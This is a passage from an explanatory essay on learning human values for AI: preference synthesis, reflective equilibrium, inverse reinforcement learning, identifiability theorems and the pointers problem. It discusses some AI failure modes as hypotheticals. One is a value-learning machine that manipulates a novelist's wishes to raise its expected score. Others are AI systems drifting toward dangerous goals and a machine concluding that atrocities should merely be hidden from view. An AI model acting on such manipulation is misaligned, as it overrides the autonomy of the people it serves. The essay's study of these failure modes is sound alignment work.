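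Preferences about preferences are harder to combine because they can oppose one another. Say that "live for today" has a weight of 0.6 and opposes "plan for the long term" with a strength of 0.5. "Plan for the long term" has a weight of 0.8 and opposes "live for today" with a strength of 1. The machine has to start somewhere, and whichever value it takes first keeps its full weight and reduces the other. Armstrong's solution is to try every order and take the average:

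| Order | Live for today | Plan for the long term |
|---|---|---|
| "Live for today" first | 0.6 | 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 |
| "Plan for the long term" first | 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 is below zero, so 0 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.65 |

People also have no settled view about many things. Somebody who has never thought about liposuction may come to oppose it if they first hear that "lazy people can cheat by" having it, and to support it if they first hear that "efficient people can optimise by" having it. Armstrong would have the machine predict what the person would think in many possible futures and average the results. It would count only futures in which the person thinks about the question and the machine doesn't manipulate them. The answer could depend on which futures qualify, and Armstrong calls this a critical problem that he has yet to solve.

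Armstrong wants the result to be "adequate" and doesn't claim that it is the only correct one. By "adequate" he means that it shouldn't be disastrous by the person's current values, and that anything they value strongly should have a strong influence unless their other values firmly oppose it. He admits that the scheme contains arbitrary choices, such as averaging over every order, which seems fair but isn't required by anything about the person. He therefore lets people's own views about the method change it to some extent. Those views can't have complete control over the method, because some people would reject any answer the machine gave them, just because they dislike being told what they want.

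His 2019 research agenda is titled *Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function*. "Synthesising" seems the right word, because the man who likes bacon had no utility function until the machine made these choices for him.

### When the order of reflection matters

Armstrong's machine can try every order, but a person has to think about things in some particular order, and this may affect where they end up. Suppose that Ruth has these reactions to four cases:

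- *Train:* it is right to divert a runaway train away from five people, although it will kill one person on the other track.
- *Flood:* it is right to divert floodwater away from a town, although it will drown one farmer.
- *Surgeon:* it is wrong to kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others.
- *Riot:* it is wrong to hang an innocent man to stop a riot that would kill many people.

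She adopts the simplest principle that fits the first two cases she considers. If a later reaction conflicts with the principle, she drops the reaction, because more cases support the principle than oppose it.

| | Train and flood first | Surgeon and riot first |
|---|---|---|
| Principle after two cases | Do whatever saves the most lives | Never kill one person to save others |
| Reactions she then drops | Surgeon and riot | Train and flood |
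| Final view | All four killings are right | All four killings are wrong |

In both orders, her principle and her judgements end up agreeing perfectly. Rawls's method allows the way she got there because it doesn't favour any type of belief when beliefs conflict, as another encyclopedia entry called *Reflective Equilibrium* explains. People revise whichever belief seems least likely to be true after thorough reflection.

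The best reply is that Ruth's reflection was not thorough. If she had kept all four reactions in mind and considered more principles, she might have noticed that the surgeon and the hangman use somebody's death to save others, whereas the farmer's death does nothing to save the town. The principle "Don't use one person's death as a means of saving others" fits all four cases, and she could have found it in either order.

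This deals with Ruth's case, but careful thought won't always lead to one answer. She might still prefer "do whatever saves the most lives" because it is simpler, and Rawls's method has no rule for how much simplicity should count. Armstrong gives an example of a man who could respond to a new fact in several ways. The man believes that humans have souls and pigs don't, so he thinks it is fine to eat pigs but wrong to defile the human body with liposuction. If he stops believing in souls, he may decide that the ability to think and suffer matters instead, and give up pork. He may decide that there is nothing to defile, and accept liposuction. Or he may keep both opinions and justify them as natural and traditional.

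Even if reflection could lead the same person to different sets of values, those sets may have a lot in common. Both versions of Ruth would save five people from drowning if nobody would lose anything by it. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any idealised version of him would want to eat as many bricks as possible. Yudkowsky's plan uses this overlap by acting only where the predictions agree. However, *CEV*, a blog post about the plan, argues that agreement becomes harder the further we extrapolate, because people's ideals differ more than their everyday wishes do. On this argument, it would be better to reconcile people's present wishes first and extrapolate afterwards.

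### Different lives, different values

The computer engineer Wei Dai has similarly argued that a machine couldn't learn one complete set of values by simulating a person in many situations, because different experiences would make them a different person with different values. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a modern computer scientist who is curious about a mathematical game. Each might have had the other's concerns if they had grown up in the other's place.

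The best reply is that reflection should begin with the person as they are now, including their memories. The computer scientist has no reason to defer to the hunter she might have been. Dai has suggested a similar approach, in which a machine could first ask a person how they would like to live while they work out their values. They might want somewhere safe, with time to think and people to talk to. The machine would then learn only from imagined lives of that kind.

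This would exclude brainwashing, but many different lives would still qualify. Carlsmith imagines meeting a woman named Suzy who loves the Stoics, moving to Delaware with her and starting to read Seneca. A person could be equally happy with the values they formed in that life and those they would have formed if they had never met her. People may also be wrong about how best to reflect. Somebody who distrusts all argument might ask to be left alone, and never learn something that would have changed their mind.

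### Why an idealised self should have any say

Even if reflection led to a single set of values, people might not have to accept them. Carlsmith points out that a being with full information would be nothing like an ordinary person with a few mistakes corrected. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain why in terms the real Carlsmith would understand, except that it is a bit like happiness. The real Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies.

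By assumption, he would agree with galaxy Joe if he became galaxy Joe. But an altruist might also become an egoist by reading a certain novel, and agreement after the event doesn't show that the novel taught them anything. A defender of idealisation therefore has to say which changes count as improvements. Carlsmith finds problems with each obvious answer:

- *Learning the facts.* This corrects mistakes such as Alfred's. But if facts can't tell a person what to want for its own sake, having more of them won't settle a conflict between two ends.
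- *Whatever the person now regards as an improvement.* They may be torn about this too, and it isn't clear why their wishes about reflection should overrule their other wishes.
- *Whatever the idealised person would regard as an improvement.* This is circular and far too easy to satisfy. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could be very glad of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith concludes that people must create some of their values by choosing them. An idealised self can advise them, but they don't have to obey. He mentions a friend who worried that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self.

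The best reply is that an idealised self gets its authority from the actual person. Alfred already wanted to make a real puppy happy, so a better-informed Alfred who loses interest in the robot is applying Alfred's own standard. Yudkowsky also limits this authority. Wise but incomprehensible future selves could warn people that they would regret something, but the machine would need much stronger grounds to follow their positive instructions.

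This reply works well for changes that a person would accept once somebody explained them. But such small corrections may do little for someone torn between caring for their parents and making art. If they must change a great deal before the conflict goes away, they have less reason to trust the person they would become.

### Four moral conditions that conflict

Sometimes further reflection can't preserve everything that a person believes. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about how to rank populations of different sizes. One of them involves four conditions, all of which many people find attractive:

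- *Quality:* there is some population of people with equally excellent lives that is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- *Dominance addition:* if everyone becomes better off and extra people are added whose lives are worth living, the population doesn't become worse.
- *Inequality aversion:* take any group of well-off people. If we add enough badly-off people, it is at least as good for everyone to be equal, at any level above that of the badly off and below that of the well off.
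- *Egalitarian dominance:* if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anybody in the other, the equal population is better.

Let a welfare of 100 stand for an excellent life, and 1, 2 or 3 for a life barely worth living. Suppose that 1,000 people at 100 are enough to satisfy the quality condition, and call this population $P_0$. Then:

1. Raise everyone in $P_0$ to 101 and add a million people at 1. By dominance addition, the new population, $P_1$, is at least as good as $P_0$.
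2. Put all 1,001,000 people at 2 instead. If a million is enough for inequality aversion, this population, $P_2$, is at least as good as $P_1$. (If it isn't, add more people in the first step.)
3. Raise everyone to 3. By egalitarian dominance, this population, $P_3$, is better than $P_2$.
4. But everyone in $P_3$ has a life barely worth living, so by the quality condition $P_0$ is at least as good as $P_3$.

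In symbols,

$$P_0 \preceq P_1 \preceq P_2 \prec P_3 \preceq P_0$$

and $P_0$ would have to be better than itself. Learning more about the world can't help, because the conditions contradict one another whatever the facts are. Anyone who accepts all four and wants a complete, transitive ranking must give one of them up. Some philosophers give up the quality condition and accept that an enormous population of barely worthwhile lives could be better than any population of excellent ones.

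Someone who never accepted all four conditions does not have this problem. Eckersley conjectures that researchers would find similar theorems for freedom, knowledge and fairness if they studied those values as closely as they have studied welfare.

Because people disagree about which condition to drop, Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible for the designer of an important AI system to choose one. He proposes that the system represent the uncertainty instead, and gives two ways to do this. One is to leave gaps in the ranking, like the gap between Lena's careers. At least two of the four comparisons have to be uncertain, because if only the one between $P_0$ and $P_3$ were left open, the other three would still imply that $P_3$ is better.

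The other way is to give probabilities to different complete rankings. Every such ranking breaks at least one condition, so if $p_i$ is the probability that condition $i$ fails in this example,

$$p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4 \ge 1$$

and at least one of the probabilities must be 1/4 or more. For a cycle of $n$ conditions, Eckersley proves that the limit is $1/n$. A hospital's decision system could act when one option was clearly more likely to be best, and otherwise ask a person. Eckersley admits that a system left with gaps has no ideal way to act, since it could wait, ask for help or choose at random, and each has drawbacks.

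A person could also use either approach. Someone who thinks there is a correct ranking they haven't found can use probabilities, and someone who is simply torn can leave gaps in their ranking. But in the second case, their preferences would still be incomplete after reflection, and they might have good reason to keep them that way.

### Whether people should want systematic values

Even so, some people do adopt one simple theory and reject whatever conflicts with it. In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) describes how people come to see their earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. For example, a woman who objects to several kinds of harm to nature may come to think of herself as an environmentalist. Ngo is mainly interested in whether AI systems might do the same and end up with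 dangerous goals.

Ngo thinks that people balance simplicity against *conservatism*, the wish to keep the values they already have. Utilitarians, who care mainly about maximising welfare, strongly favour simplicity, which can lead them to give up things they used to value. Ngo imagines someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful. Here an end has become a means, the reverse of what happened to Mill's miser.

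A commenter on Ngo's essay asks why anyone would simplify their values. If a person cares about three things for their own sake, the commenter argues, a simpler value that roughly covers all three is at most a useful shortcut. Ngo replies that people's values are often too vague to keep as they are. A person may value both honesty and kindness without knowing what to do when they conflict, or even what counts as a lie. Carlsmith discusses two other possible motives, a liking for systematic values and the wish to avoid money pumps, but finds that they don't fully explain why ethics matters to him.

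In his reply, Ngo explains why people might want to make their values clearer, but he doesn't show that they must make them simpler. The man could settle each conflict between honesty and kindness as it arose and build up a long list of exceptions. Ngo says that the idea is speculative, and that people rarely feel any urge to systematise their taste in food. He also describes the opposite process, in which someone who values friendship in general comes to care mostly about a few particular friends.

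Other writers argue that strong coherence, meaning always pursuing one fixed utility function, is unnatural for minds like ours. People learn from what worked in particular situations, so they acquire many separate influences on their choices, which are stronger in some situations than in others, and no single set of final goals. Most people would refuse a pill that made them maximise one fixed function, because it would destroy much of what they care about.

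In a related argument, *Ah Motiva 2* (tsvibt, 2025) holds that a human value isn't one piece of brain, one concept or one plan. For example, seeing an old friend may bring warmth that soon fades because the two have lost their old ways of being together. If the claim is right, a utility function with an entry for "friendship" could leave out much of what friendship is to them. But tsvibt limits this claim to people as they are now, and allows that a more neatly organised mind might keep its values separate.

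Coherence need not be as bad as the argument about the pill implies, because a utility function can be extremely complicated and can weigh the same thing differently in different situations. People could therefore refuse a pill that would make them utilitarians and still take one that only removed cycles like Francene's. The objection to a *fixed* function is harder to answer. Someone who took the pill could no longer revise their ends as Dewey described, and would be stuck with any mistakes they or the pill's designer had made.

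How much a person would lose also depends on what they change. Francene only has to give up a preference between two cities. If Ruth decides to do whatever saves the most lives, she has to give up her objection to killing a healthy patient.

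## Learning values from people who have stable ends

If the terminal-value view is right, and a person's ends are stable and consistent enough for one function to represent them, a machine could try to learn that function by watching what the person does. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes the boldest version of this plan, in which the machine learns everything a person cares about and then pursues it more capably than the person could. Copying people is a more modest aim, because a machine that copies a driver can at best drive as well as the driver, mistakes included. A machine that had learned what the driver wanted from the journey might find a better way to get it.

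Shah allows the learner unlimited computing power and data, and even lets it put people in simulated worlds with false memories and watch how they react. Nobody could do this, but the assumption is useful because if a learner would fail even under these conditions, a shortage of data isn't the cause.

A person's actions depend on what they want, what they believe, and how well they turn the two into a decision. A learner that sees only a woman carrying an umbrella under a clear sky cannot tell whether she expects rain and wants to stay dry, thinks the umbrella looks elegant, or picked it up out of habit.

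### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The idea took its standard form from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* illustrates it with self-driving cars. An engineer would struggle to write down exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, but could record people driving and search for rewards that fit. The basic method works like this:

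1. List the states a person can be in, the actions open to them, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another.
2. Record the person's *policy*, meaning what they do in each state.
3. Assume that this policy is the best one for some unknown reward function.
4. Find every reward function for which it would be the best.
5. Choose one of them.

Imagine a man who decides every hour whether to spend the next one in his kitchen or his study, and always chooses the kitchen. Let $R_K$ and $R_S$ be the rewards of an hour in each room, and let $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, make later rewards count for less. If he keeps to his policy, the long-run values of being in the two rooms are

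$$V_K = R_K + \gamma V_K, \qquad V_S = R_S + \gamma V_K.$$

His policy is the best one if $V_K \ge V_S$, which simplifies to $R_K \ge R_S$.

Ng and Russell proved the general version. Let $a_1$ be the action that the person takes in each state. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, and $P_a$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$. The expression $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the long-run value of each state, calculated as we did for the two rooms. The condition requires that no other action leads, on average, to a better next state than $a_1$ does.

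Many reward functions pass this test. The kitchen could be worth 1 and the study 0, or the kitchen 100 and the study 99. Both could be worth 0, since a man who wants nothing can't do better by going elsewhere. The Gradient points out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any policy.

Ng and Russell therefore add rules for choosing among the candidates. The first favours rewards that make the person's action much better than the next best one, within a fixed limit, and the second favours small rewards. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the first rule gives the kitchen 1 and the study −1, and a slight preference for small rewards doesn't change this. These rewards imply that the man hates his study, when he may like it almost as much as the kitchen. The rules give the engineer a definite answer without adding any evidence about the man.

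In practice the learner sees only some of what a person does, and there are too many states to list. Ng and Russell's method for such cases describes each state $s$ by a few features $f_i(s)$, such as a car's average speed, and gives each feature a weight $w_i$. The reward is the weighted total:

$$R(s) = \sum_i w_i f_i(s)$$

The algorithm starts with a random policy as a rival to the human's. It then looks for feature weights under which the human does much better than the rival, finds the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list of rivals, and repeats the process. If a driver cares about something that none of the features describes, such as not splashing people at bus stops, repeating the process will never reveal it.

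### One behaviour and many explanations

Step 3 assumes that people do what is best by their own lights, which they often don't. A common repair is to assume that they are *noisily* rational, so that they usually pick better actions but sometimes slip. If $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is, then

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

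This works for random slips, but many human mistakes are regular. A smoker might buy a packet on 99 mornings out of 100, although on reflection he would put his health first. The formula implies that $e^{\beta\,\Delta Q} = 99$, so the learner infers that he values buying over not buying by $4.6/\beta$. As he gives in more regularly, the learner assigns a higher probability to the hypothesis that he wants cigarettes.

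It seems natural to have the learner work out the person's mistakes as well as their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's intelligence, habits and biases. A pair fits a policy $\pi$ if

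$$p(R) = \pi.$$

They assume that the learner already knows the whole policy, so that it can predict what the person would do in every situation. Even then, very different pairs fit. Yudkowsky's brother, who gives his sister penicillin, could be any of these people:

| What he wants | How he decides | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| His sister to live | Picks the action that is best by his own lights | Gives penicillin |
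| His sister to die | Picks the action that is worst by his own lights | Gives penicillin |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine, whatever he wants | Gives penicillin |

The man who wants his sister to die is an instance of a general construction. For any planner $p$, define a reversed planner $-p$ that does with each reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. The man who wants nothing illustrates a wider problem. A planner that always produces the policy $\pi$ will produce it from *any* reward function, so the brother's behaviour is compatible with his wanting anything at all.

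If he changes his behaviour in a new situation, that is evidence of a goal only if we assume that this kind of flexibility usually comes from having one. Suppose he stopped giving his sister penicillin when he learned that she was allergic. Most people would take this as proof that he cared about her, and researchers who run devaluation experiments reason in the same way, but he could also be following a detailed routine that includes "stop if she is allergic".

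### Why the simplest explanation is the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many fit the data, doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

One might expect a realistic pair to win, because "he wants his sister to live" is much shorter than a list of everything he does. But the brother's planner and reward function together determine everything he does. A program that generates the pair therefore needs only a short extra instruction, at most $c$ bits long, to generate the policy:

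$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c$$

A program that generates the policy in turn needs only a short extra instruction to generate the man who wants nothing, whose planner simply *is* the policy:

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c$$

Together these inequalities give $K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + 2c$, so no explanation of the brother's behaviour can be much simpler than the explanation that he wants nothing. The explanation that he seeks his sister's death and always fails is also about as simple as the explanation that he wants her to live, since it adds only two minus signs to the program.

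The realistic pair is probably much more complex than the empty one, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Suppose, for illustration, that the policy takes a million bits to describe and the realistic pair takes 1.2 million. The usual way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit, which would make the realistic pair less likely than the empty one by a factor of about $2^{200{,}000}$.

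Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last part but don't prove it. Their reasons are plausible. Judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures, and when Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais choices, the participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Nobody has found a short rule that captures such judgements. Even if the conjecture is false, the realistic pair would at best tie with the empty one and with its own reversal, so the learner still couldn't choose.

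The ambiguity could also lead a machine to manipulate people. Imagine a novelist who, left alone, achieves 60 out of 100 by his own standards, and a machine that could persuade him to care only about writing quick thrillers. It thinks there is a 5% chance that the new wish would count as what he really wants, in which case he would score 100. Otherwise the thrillers would score 58 by his old standards. The expected score is then

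$$0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 58 = 60.1,$$

so a machine that maximised it would persuade him, though it was 95% sure that this went against his wishes. The numbers are mine, but the structure is Armstrong and Mindermann's.

### Assumptions that people already share

People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Since the theorem applies to them too, they must be relying on assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. One might be that people rarely work steadily against their own ends, which would rule out the brother who wants his sister dead. So the theorem shows that values can't be learned from behaviour alone, but not that a machine with suitable assumptions would fail to learn them.

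One way to learn a person's values is to look at the reasoning in their head as well as their behavior. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She might call because she wants money and thinks he is unlikely to have those two cards. She might also call because she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and thinks his confidence suggests that he does have them. An observer could tell these motives apart by seeing whether she worked out the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. This may be easy with a computer program, but with a brain the observer would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

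Researchers can also study people in tasks where what they want seems obvious. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and describes earlier work of this kind, including a study that estimated drivers' skill by assuming they didn't want to hit obstacles. A machine that learned how people make mistakes in such tasks could allow for similar mistakes elsewhere. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related example from sport. If we assume that a player who is serving gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, we can infer what the player believes about the effects of different actions. This approach seems promising, but someone who is good at avoiding obstacles may be bad at choosing a career, so a model of their mistakes may not carry over to the choices that matter most.

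The state of the world is also evidence of what people value. Robohub's *learning preferences by looking at the world* suggests that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot should usually leave things alone unless it has a reason to change them. For instance, if everyone has worn a path around a flower bed, they probably want the flowers. The robot has to assume people made the path on purpose, but some things, such as litter, are where they are because nobody cared.

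Wei Dai suggests that a machine should first ask people how they want to live while they work out their values. This also depends on an assumption about mistakes. In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah says it assumes that people may be mistaken in anything they do, except in what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thinks this is better than most such assumptions, but it could still be wrong. For example, people say they want freedom from manipulation, but some of them might have done better to let the machine argue with them about what they care about.

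### What stays hidden even when the planner is known

Even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how a person plans, a learner cannot tell some reward functions apart. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Researchers call a reward function *partially identifiable* when the data rule out some candidates but leave more than one.

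Some of the remaining ambiguity comes from *potential shaping*. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For example, someone with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ goes to the supermarket for chocolate. The supermarket has a potential of 5, and every other state has a potential of 0.

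| Step | Only the chocolate is rewarding | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Going from home to the shop | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Going from the shop to eating chocolate | 10 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 |
| Waiting in the shop | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |

The trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 in the original version and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 after shaping. Going to the shop and waiting there forever is worth 0 in both, because the small penalties for waiting together cancel the 4.5. Every plan that starts at home has the same value in both versions, so we can't tell from the person's behaviour which version is true.

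Potential shaping makes it hard to read a person's terminal values off a learned reward function. After shaping, arriving at the shop looks like something the person enjoys for its own sake, and chocolate looks half as attractive as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) still gives this ambiguity as the limit on what expert behaviour can reveal without further assumptions. But potential shaping never changes which plan is best, even in a new environment, so a machine could be very good at getting people chocolate while being quite wrong about which part of the trip they valued for its own sake.

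A different kind of ambiguity is more dangerous. A learner can move reward between the possible results of an action, as long as the average stays the same. The brother's sister has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, and he values her life at 1 and her death at 0. Now imagine a second brother who feels the same when he withholds the drug, but who, having given it, puts her life at 0.8 and her death at 1.8. For him, giving penicillin is worth

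$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 1.8 = 0.9,$$

exactly as it is for the first brother. As long as the odds stay the same, the two will behave identically.

Then the bacteria become resistant, and penicillin gives only a 20% chance of survival. The first brother now gets 0.2 from giving it and 0.3 from withholding it, so he stops. The second gets 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.6 from giving it, so he continues. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the learned value of an action can be wrong by any amount once the probabilities of its results have changed.

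The second brother is bizarre because his feelings about his sister's death depend on what he did beforehand. If we assume that he values her life equally whatever he did, choosing penicillin shows that he wants her to live. This assumption suits the terminal-value view because it treats the outcome as what people care about. It would misrepresent some people, though, such as a runner who wants to win but would not enjoy winning by cheating.

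*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, in a standard model of noisy planning, a learner can also resolve the ambiguity by observing behavior under the same rewards in sufficiently different environments, or in people who discount the future at two different rates. Skalse and colleagues add that combining two types of data narrows the possible rewards when each type leaves something different unclear. Most types of data seem to leave similar things unclear in a single environment, so seeing a person in new circumstances is probably more useful than collecting another type of data in the old ones.

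All these results assume that the learner has the right model of the planner, but a good fit to behaviour doesn't show that the model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a popular model of noisy planning can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. A learner using that model will therefore find a reward function for the smoker, whether or not it matches what he wants.

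### Inferring values from other values

People also care about far more than they ever get to act on. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), he calls the task of predicting such values from a limited sample the *value generalisation problem*. The problem gets worse as machines become more capable, because they can bring about more outcomes that nobody has ever reacted to.

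Statistics can predict some of what a person values. Spotify, for example, uses the tastes of other listeners to predict which unfamiliar bands a person will like. But many of the things people care about depend on their own circumstances, and there are no earlier reactions to learn from when a technology is new or a catastrophe is unprecedented. Many AI safety researchers conclude that human values are too complex to predict.

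de Font-Reaulx thinks this is a mistake, because most values follow from other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, since it would threaten his health. In the same way, if Miriam doesn't want the flu and believes that a vaccine helps to prevent it, we can predict that she will want the vaccine. We can also reason in the other direction. If we see her getting vaccinated, we can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid the flu. (He also appeals to evidence that the brain computes expected values on one scale, which neuroscientists dispute.)

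On his account, the value of an outcome $o$ is its value for its own sake, $r(o)$, plus the difference it makes to other things the person values, $x_1$ to $x_n$:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The impact on $x$ is the expected value of $x$ happening or not happening if $o$ occurs, minus the same quantity if $o$ doesn't occur:

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\big]$$

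The probabilities are the person's own. He gives no figures, so let Miriam put having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She thinks her risk is 5% with the vaccine and 15% without. Then

$$\text{Impact} = (-100 \times 0.05 + 0 \times 0.95) - (-100 \times 0.15 + 0 \times 0.85) = -5 + 15 = 10.$$

If she also dislikes injections enough to put this one at −2 for its own sake, then

$$V(\text{vaccinated}) = -2 + 10 = 8.$$

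The formula's probabilities should reflect what the vaccine would *cause*. If careful people are more likely to get vaccinated, vaccinated people will catch the flu less often even if the vaccine does nothing. The sum should also count each good only once. If Miriam dreads the flu partly because she would miss work, the −100 already includes the missed work.

Now suppose that the virus mutates and the vaccine stops working. Miriam reads about it and puts her risk at 15% with or without the vaccine. The impact falls to zero and the total to −2, so a structured learner, which represents why she wanted the vaccine, predicts that she will refuse it. A learner with only a flat list, in which "vaccinated" has a value of 8, will keep booking appointments. If a new nasal spray cut her risk to 10%, the structured learner could predict that she would value it at 5, less whatever she dislikes about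 using it. The flat learner would have no basis for a prediction.

de Font-Reaulx blames this failure on utility functions. A utility function can record that Miriam values both the vaccine and being free of the flu, but it can't record that she values the vaccine *because* she values being free of the flu. He adds that inverse reinforcement learning often treats this total value as though it were reward, and so mistakes being vaccinated for something she finds rewarding in itself.

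This seems right about a function with an entry for "vaccinated", but it isn't a problem for utility functions in general. Yudkowsky's decision-maker also has a utility function, and it still responds correctly when penicillin stops working, because that function has no entry for the drug. So the learner needs to keep ends separate from beliefs about how to reach them. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning already has the tools to do this when the learner has a model of the world.

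The harder task is to find out which structure is the right one. Suppose a machine has learned that being vaccinated is worth 8 to Miriam. Several explanations add up to 8:

| Explanation | Own sake, $r$ | Impact | Value now | Value if the vaccine stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She fears the flu and dislikes needles | −2 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| She sees vaccination as a duty and fears the flu a little | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
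| She values being vaccinated purely for its own sake | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The machine can separate them by observing what she does when the impact is zero, which is outcome devaluation again. Otherwise it needs information about her ends or beliefs from another source. The ambiguity that Armstrong, Mindermann and Skalse described therefore also affects the structured learner. The structure lets it infer more about Miriam only after it has correctly identified her basic ends.

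How far it can extend them depends on the case. The scorpion is easy because nearly everyone values their health, so the prediction about Macron's cousin relies partly on what people have in common, which is the kind of evidence Spotify uses. Large catastrophes are easy too, because they would destroy almost anything a person could care about. But if an outcome helps one end and harms another, as when a job offers Lena more interesting work but less time with her family, the learner must also know how much each end matters to her. And if a person would come to value something new for its own sake, as Mill's miser did with money, the learner can't predict this from their other values, because $r(o)$ is by definition the part of the value that doesn't come from anything else.

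The person's beliefs matter too, and they may be false. If Miriam hasn't heard about the mutation, the vaccine is still worth 8 by her beliefs but −2 by the machine's. Should the machine book the appointment? De Font-Reaulx raises the same question about someone who smokes only because they wrongly think it is nearly harmless, and leaves it open. The machine can tell Miriam about the mutation. If she doesn't believe it, the machine has to choose between what she asks for and what it thinks would serve her ends, and it could be wrong about the vaccine or about her ends.

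### Ends that belong to a person's picture of the world

So far the learner and the person have agreed on what "flu" and "vaccinated" mean. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that this agreement hides a deeper difficulty. People care about trees, friends and happiness, which they don't observe directly but infer from what they sense, such as the light reaching their eyes. Statisticians call such inferred quantities *latent variables*. Each person's values concern the latent variables in their own model of the world, and a machine may have a very different model.

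People also want those things to be real. Someone who wants their friends to be happy wouldn't settle for friends who merely look happy, and someone whose neighbour disappeared ten years ago may hope that the neighbour is living well, even though they will never find out. So a machine can't succeed just by making people *believe* that the world is as they want it. Wentworth imagines a woman ranking possible worlds from pictures that a machine shows her. She gives a low rank to worlds in which she notices mass graves in a news photograph, but ranks worlds normally if the same killing goes on and the pictures don't show it. The machine may infer that she wants genocide kept out of the news.

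The woman's values may be about things that don't exist, in which case the machine can't simply satisfy what they are really about. Suppose she wants ghosts to be happy, and there are no ghosts. If the machine uses her model of the world, it will make bad predictions wherever she is wrong, but her wish has no meaning in the machine's own model, which contains no ghosts. Wentworth calls the task of matching the things in a person's model to things in the world the *pointers problem*.

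Miriam's flu could raise a mild version of this problem. Perhaps she uses "flu" for any illness that puts her in bed with a fever, while the machine has a separate category for each virus. If it attaches her −100 only to influenza, it will assign no value to a drug that prevents the others, although she would gladly take it. A doctor would ask her a question or two to find out what she means.

A machine should be able to identify what many ends refer to. Wentworth thinks that "tree" refers to a pattern that even an alien could recognise, because examining one tree tells you something about the next. The same is probably true of a particular person, so a machine should be able to work out who Miriam's sister is. Ends that depend on things that don't exist, such as ghosts or perhaps souls, are harder. The machine would have to predict what the person would care about after learning the truth,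 and the man in Armstrong's example who stops believing in souls could come to care about any of several things.

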